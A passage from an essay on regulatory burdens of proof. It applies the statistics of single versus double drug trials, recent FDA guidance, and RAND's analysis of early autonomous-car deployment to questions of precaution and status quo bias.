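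Accepting confirmatory evidence in place of a second successful trial lowers the burden of proof unless that evidence distinguishes working drugs from useless ones equally well. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. A second success is then 36 times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one, and the confirmatory evidence would have to favor a working drug as strongly. A successful trial of the same drug in a closely related disease might be strong enough. A plausible mechanism usually would not be, because many drugs that fail in late trials also had plausible mechanisms.

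If one candidate drug in ten works and the confirmatory evidence adds nothing, 20% of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless, compared with 0.7% after two. But requiring two trials would mean rejecting 19% of the working drugs, up from 10% with one trial.

Requiring each trial to succeed separately also rejects more working drugs than is necessary to keep out inert ones. If both trials measure the same effect, the FDA could pool them and require an estimate 3.23 standard errors above zero. An inert drug would pass as rarely as before, and the agency would reject only about 9% of the working drugs. The best reason for two trials is that they can differ in design, so a hidden flaw in one is less likely to affect the other.

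The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance issued in June, describes when a company can rely on one trial. The company will generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the drug in a related disease, or a trial that is "highly persuasive" on its own, with a clinically important outcome and consistent results across subgroups.

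The draft treats the one-sided 2.5% level as common practice, but the FDA may expect a stricter level when there is little prior reason to think the drug works. It may accept a looser one when a disease is severe or rare and lacks good treatments, weighing greater uncertainty against "the risk of rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy". These are the considerations in Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula. However, the FDA gives no levels for particular diseases, so companies must negotiate them case by case.

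A second draft, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers trials that combine new data with a prior. The agency cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, which it approved in 2022 after an analysis that drew on an earlier trial. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, finds it discouraging that the first method the FDA proposes for setting the success criterion is to match a conventional false-positive rate. In the normal model used here, that method cancels the effect of the prior, because every Bayesian rule approves a drug when its z-score passes some cut-off, and the cut-off that approves useless drugs 2.5% of the time is 1.96 whatever the prior.

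The FDA has gone further for rare diseases. *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes draft guidance from February on therapies tailored to individual patients. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October the agency announced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs.

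The one-trial default partly confirms existing practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 drugs most often had one supporting study. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials still raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

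European regulators are more cautious. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the European Medicines Agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only with evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% standard. In September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The article also describes a new risk for companies that rely on one trial. If supply or conduct problems have a 4% chance of ruining a trial, the chance of ending up with no usable trial rises from 0.16% with two trials to 4% with one.

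The FDA's policy could still change, since both main drafts are non-binding and Prasad and Makary have left their posts. According to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026), Makary resigned in May, his successor's resignation took effect on December 4, and Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner.

### Cars slightly safer than human drivers

Human drivers are the default on the road, and their record is poor. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, put US road deaths in 2015 at 35,200, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the US research institute RAND. In *The Enemy of Good*, RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the harm from delaying the replacement of human drivers. They compared a policy that lets people buy highly automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver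 with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Nobody knows how fast people will adopt such cars or how fast the cars will improve, so Kalra and Groves ran the comparison under 500 scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, allowing the cars early could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Over 15 years, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

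The early policy has no long-term regret in any scenario explored, while waiting has a worst-case regret of over half a million lives. If these scenarios covered all the possibilities, no burden of proof based on K could justify waiting.

Most of the lives saved in the larger estimates must come from improvement after the cars are on sale. If the toll stayed at 35,200 a year and cars that were 10% safer replaced every human driver at once, they would prevent 3,520 deaths a year, or about 106,000 in 30 years. Saving half a million lives requires cars that get much better, and sooner than they would under the strict policy. Kalra and Groves assume that early use speeds up improvement. If developers could learn as much from test fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths, though there would still be some whenever the available cars were already safer than human drivers.

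#### Proving a small improvement

Kalra and Groves take the cars' safety as known, but a regulator has to estimate it. Suppose the regulator knows the human rate of fatal crashes exactly and tests at the 5% significance level whether a car is safer than human drivers. To have an even chance of passing, a car that is 10% safer must cover the distance over which human drivers would have about 270 fatal crashes. A car that is 75% safer needs only the distance over which they would have about five such crashes. Over that shorter distance, the car that is 10% safer would pass about 6% of the time.

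A regulator who asks for strong statistical proof of any improvement may therefore admit only cars that are much safer, which comes close to the policy that *The Enemy of Good* found would lead to many more road deaths. The regulator has to choose the performance threshold and the statistical cut-off together.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes comparisons of its crash record with human benchmarks, and its researchers report substantially fewer injury crashes per mile. This is much better evidence than Kalra and Groves had, but it comes from the company itself and covers only the places and conditions in which the taxis operate. Using it to predict deaths also assumes that the cars avoid fatal crashes as well as they avoid less serious ones. The same gap between common and rare failures made the hospital's infusion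 pump hard to judge.

#### Could early failures set back adoption?

A fatal crash caused by software may anger people more than one caused by a tired driver. If the public then turned against automated cars, early deployment could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The chance of a backlash that would justify waiting depends on how many lives could be saved or lost. Suppose early deployment would save 10,000 lives without a backlash and lose 500,000 with one. Waiting would be better if the chance of a backlash were above about 2%. If early deployment would save 500,000 lives without a backlash, the chance would have to be above 50%.

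Waiting would reduce this risk but not remove it. Based on the 2015 death toll, cars that were 90% safer would still kill about 3,520 people a year if they replaced every human driver, so the public will have to accept some deaths caused by software under any policy. One case suggests that a backlash can stay limited. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the taxi business, but Waymo kept expanding. A failure at a company with many more cars on the road might have wider effects.

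### The default's long record

As the basic model showed, knowing the default's value exactly does not by itself justify a burden of proof, though people often defer to an established method because they know how it behaves. A long record shows how good the default is, and that may be a reason to replace it. For example, Montazerhodjat and Lo cite a five-year survival rate of 1% for people with advanced pancreatic cancer.

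The argument is stronger when the record covers rare or slow harms that a trial would miss. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. This matters most for a disease such as diabetes, where patients may take a drug for decades and already have alternatives.

The argument for deference is weaker in driving, because human drivers regularly cause deaths. There is still reason for some caution about failures that nobody has seen yet, because human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, whereas one faulty software update could affect every car that receives it on the same day.

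### Irreversible harm

Death is irreversible whether a bad drug causes it or a good drug arrives too late to prevent it, so irreversibility alone does not favour the default. It is more useful to compare how easily each decision can be corrected, since an early switch does little harm if a regulator can reverse it quickly.

Drug approval gives this argument some support. Some side effects appear only years later, after many people have taken the drug, and companies have reasons to resist withdrawing it. But a wrongful refusal to approve a drug is often permanent too.

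Automated cars are easier to correct than drugs. A company can ground its fleet or change its software within days, and a regulator can limit the number of cars at first, so that an unexpected fault harms fewer people. The main exception is a loss of public trust, which a software update can't reverse. In both fields, the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to introduce the new method gradually rather than wait a long time.

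### The precautionary principle

According to the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm even when the evidence for it is uncertain. A strong version requires the proponent of a new technology to show that it is safe. The rule that minimizes worst-case loss, and so never switches, is an extreme case.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing. Most choices, including doing nothing, carry some risk of serious harm, so applying it consistently would forbid every option. He thinks people get advice from the principle only by ignoring some risks, typically those of the situation they are used to. An example would be refusing a cancer drug because it may be toxic, without counting deaths from the cancer. Regret avoids this mistake because it counts the losses from acting and from not acting.

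The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a more limited version. He argues that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat, and that the response should be proportionate. A proportionate precaution must be consistent, meaning that the reasoning behind it does not also rule it out. When several precautions pass this test, Steel prefers the one with fewer drawbacks.

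A strict approval standard for a new diabetes drug can pass Steel's test, because patients who wait have other treatments and the delay threatens them less than a dangerous drug would. The same standard for a pancreatic cancer drug probably fails, because the delay threatens lives. Waiting for cars that are 90% safer than human drivers also fails if Kalra and Groves are right, since the precaution would lead to more of the deaths it is meant to prevent. A limited release with monitoring does better, because it guards against hidden faults with less delay. Steel's version therefore supports deference for some drugs but gives little support for a long wait for automated cars. Sunstein's objection applies to both fields whenever a regulator counts only the risks of the new option.

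### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Some deference may reflect only a preference for whatever is already in place. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a *reversal test* to detect this preference. If someone objects to increasing a quantity, one asks whether decreasing it would be an improvement. Someone who objects to both changes needs to explain why the present level is about right, and if they can't, it is reasonable to suspect bias.

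The FDA's 2.5% level is a natural candidate. Anyone who thinks 5% is too lax and 1% too strict for every drug needs to explain why one level suits such different diseases. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's results, 2.5% is not the best level for any of the 25 diseases, although HIV/AIDS comes close at 2.8%. A single level is simple and hard for companies to manipulate, but the same would be true of 5%.

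One can also reverse the roles of the default and the challenger. If every car were already automated and 10% safer than one driven by a human, going back to human drivers would cause 3,520 more deaths a year at the 2015 toll, and few people would accept that change on safety grounds. Someone who would reject it but also opposes the move to automated cars has to point to a difference between the two changes, such as the cost of the transition or doubt about the 10%.

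With any cut-off above zero, the decision can depend on which method is already in use. Under the 5% test, the hospital keeps its old check although the new one did better. If the new check had been in use and a supplier had proposed the old one, the hospital would have kept the new one on the same data. Favoring the existing method is defensible if switching is expensive, or if new proposals are usually worse than what they would replace.

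A strict standard of proof for drug approval can be defended on the grounds that companies profit from approval and an easy test would encourage them to submit weak drugs. Companies that make automated cars have similar incentives, which justifies independent checks of their data. It is harder to see how those incentives could justify waiting once the checks show that the cars are safer.
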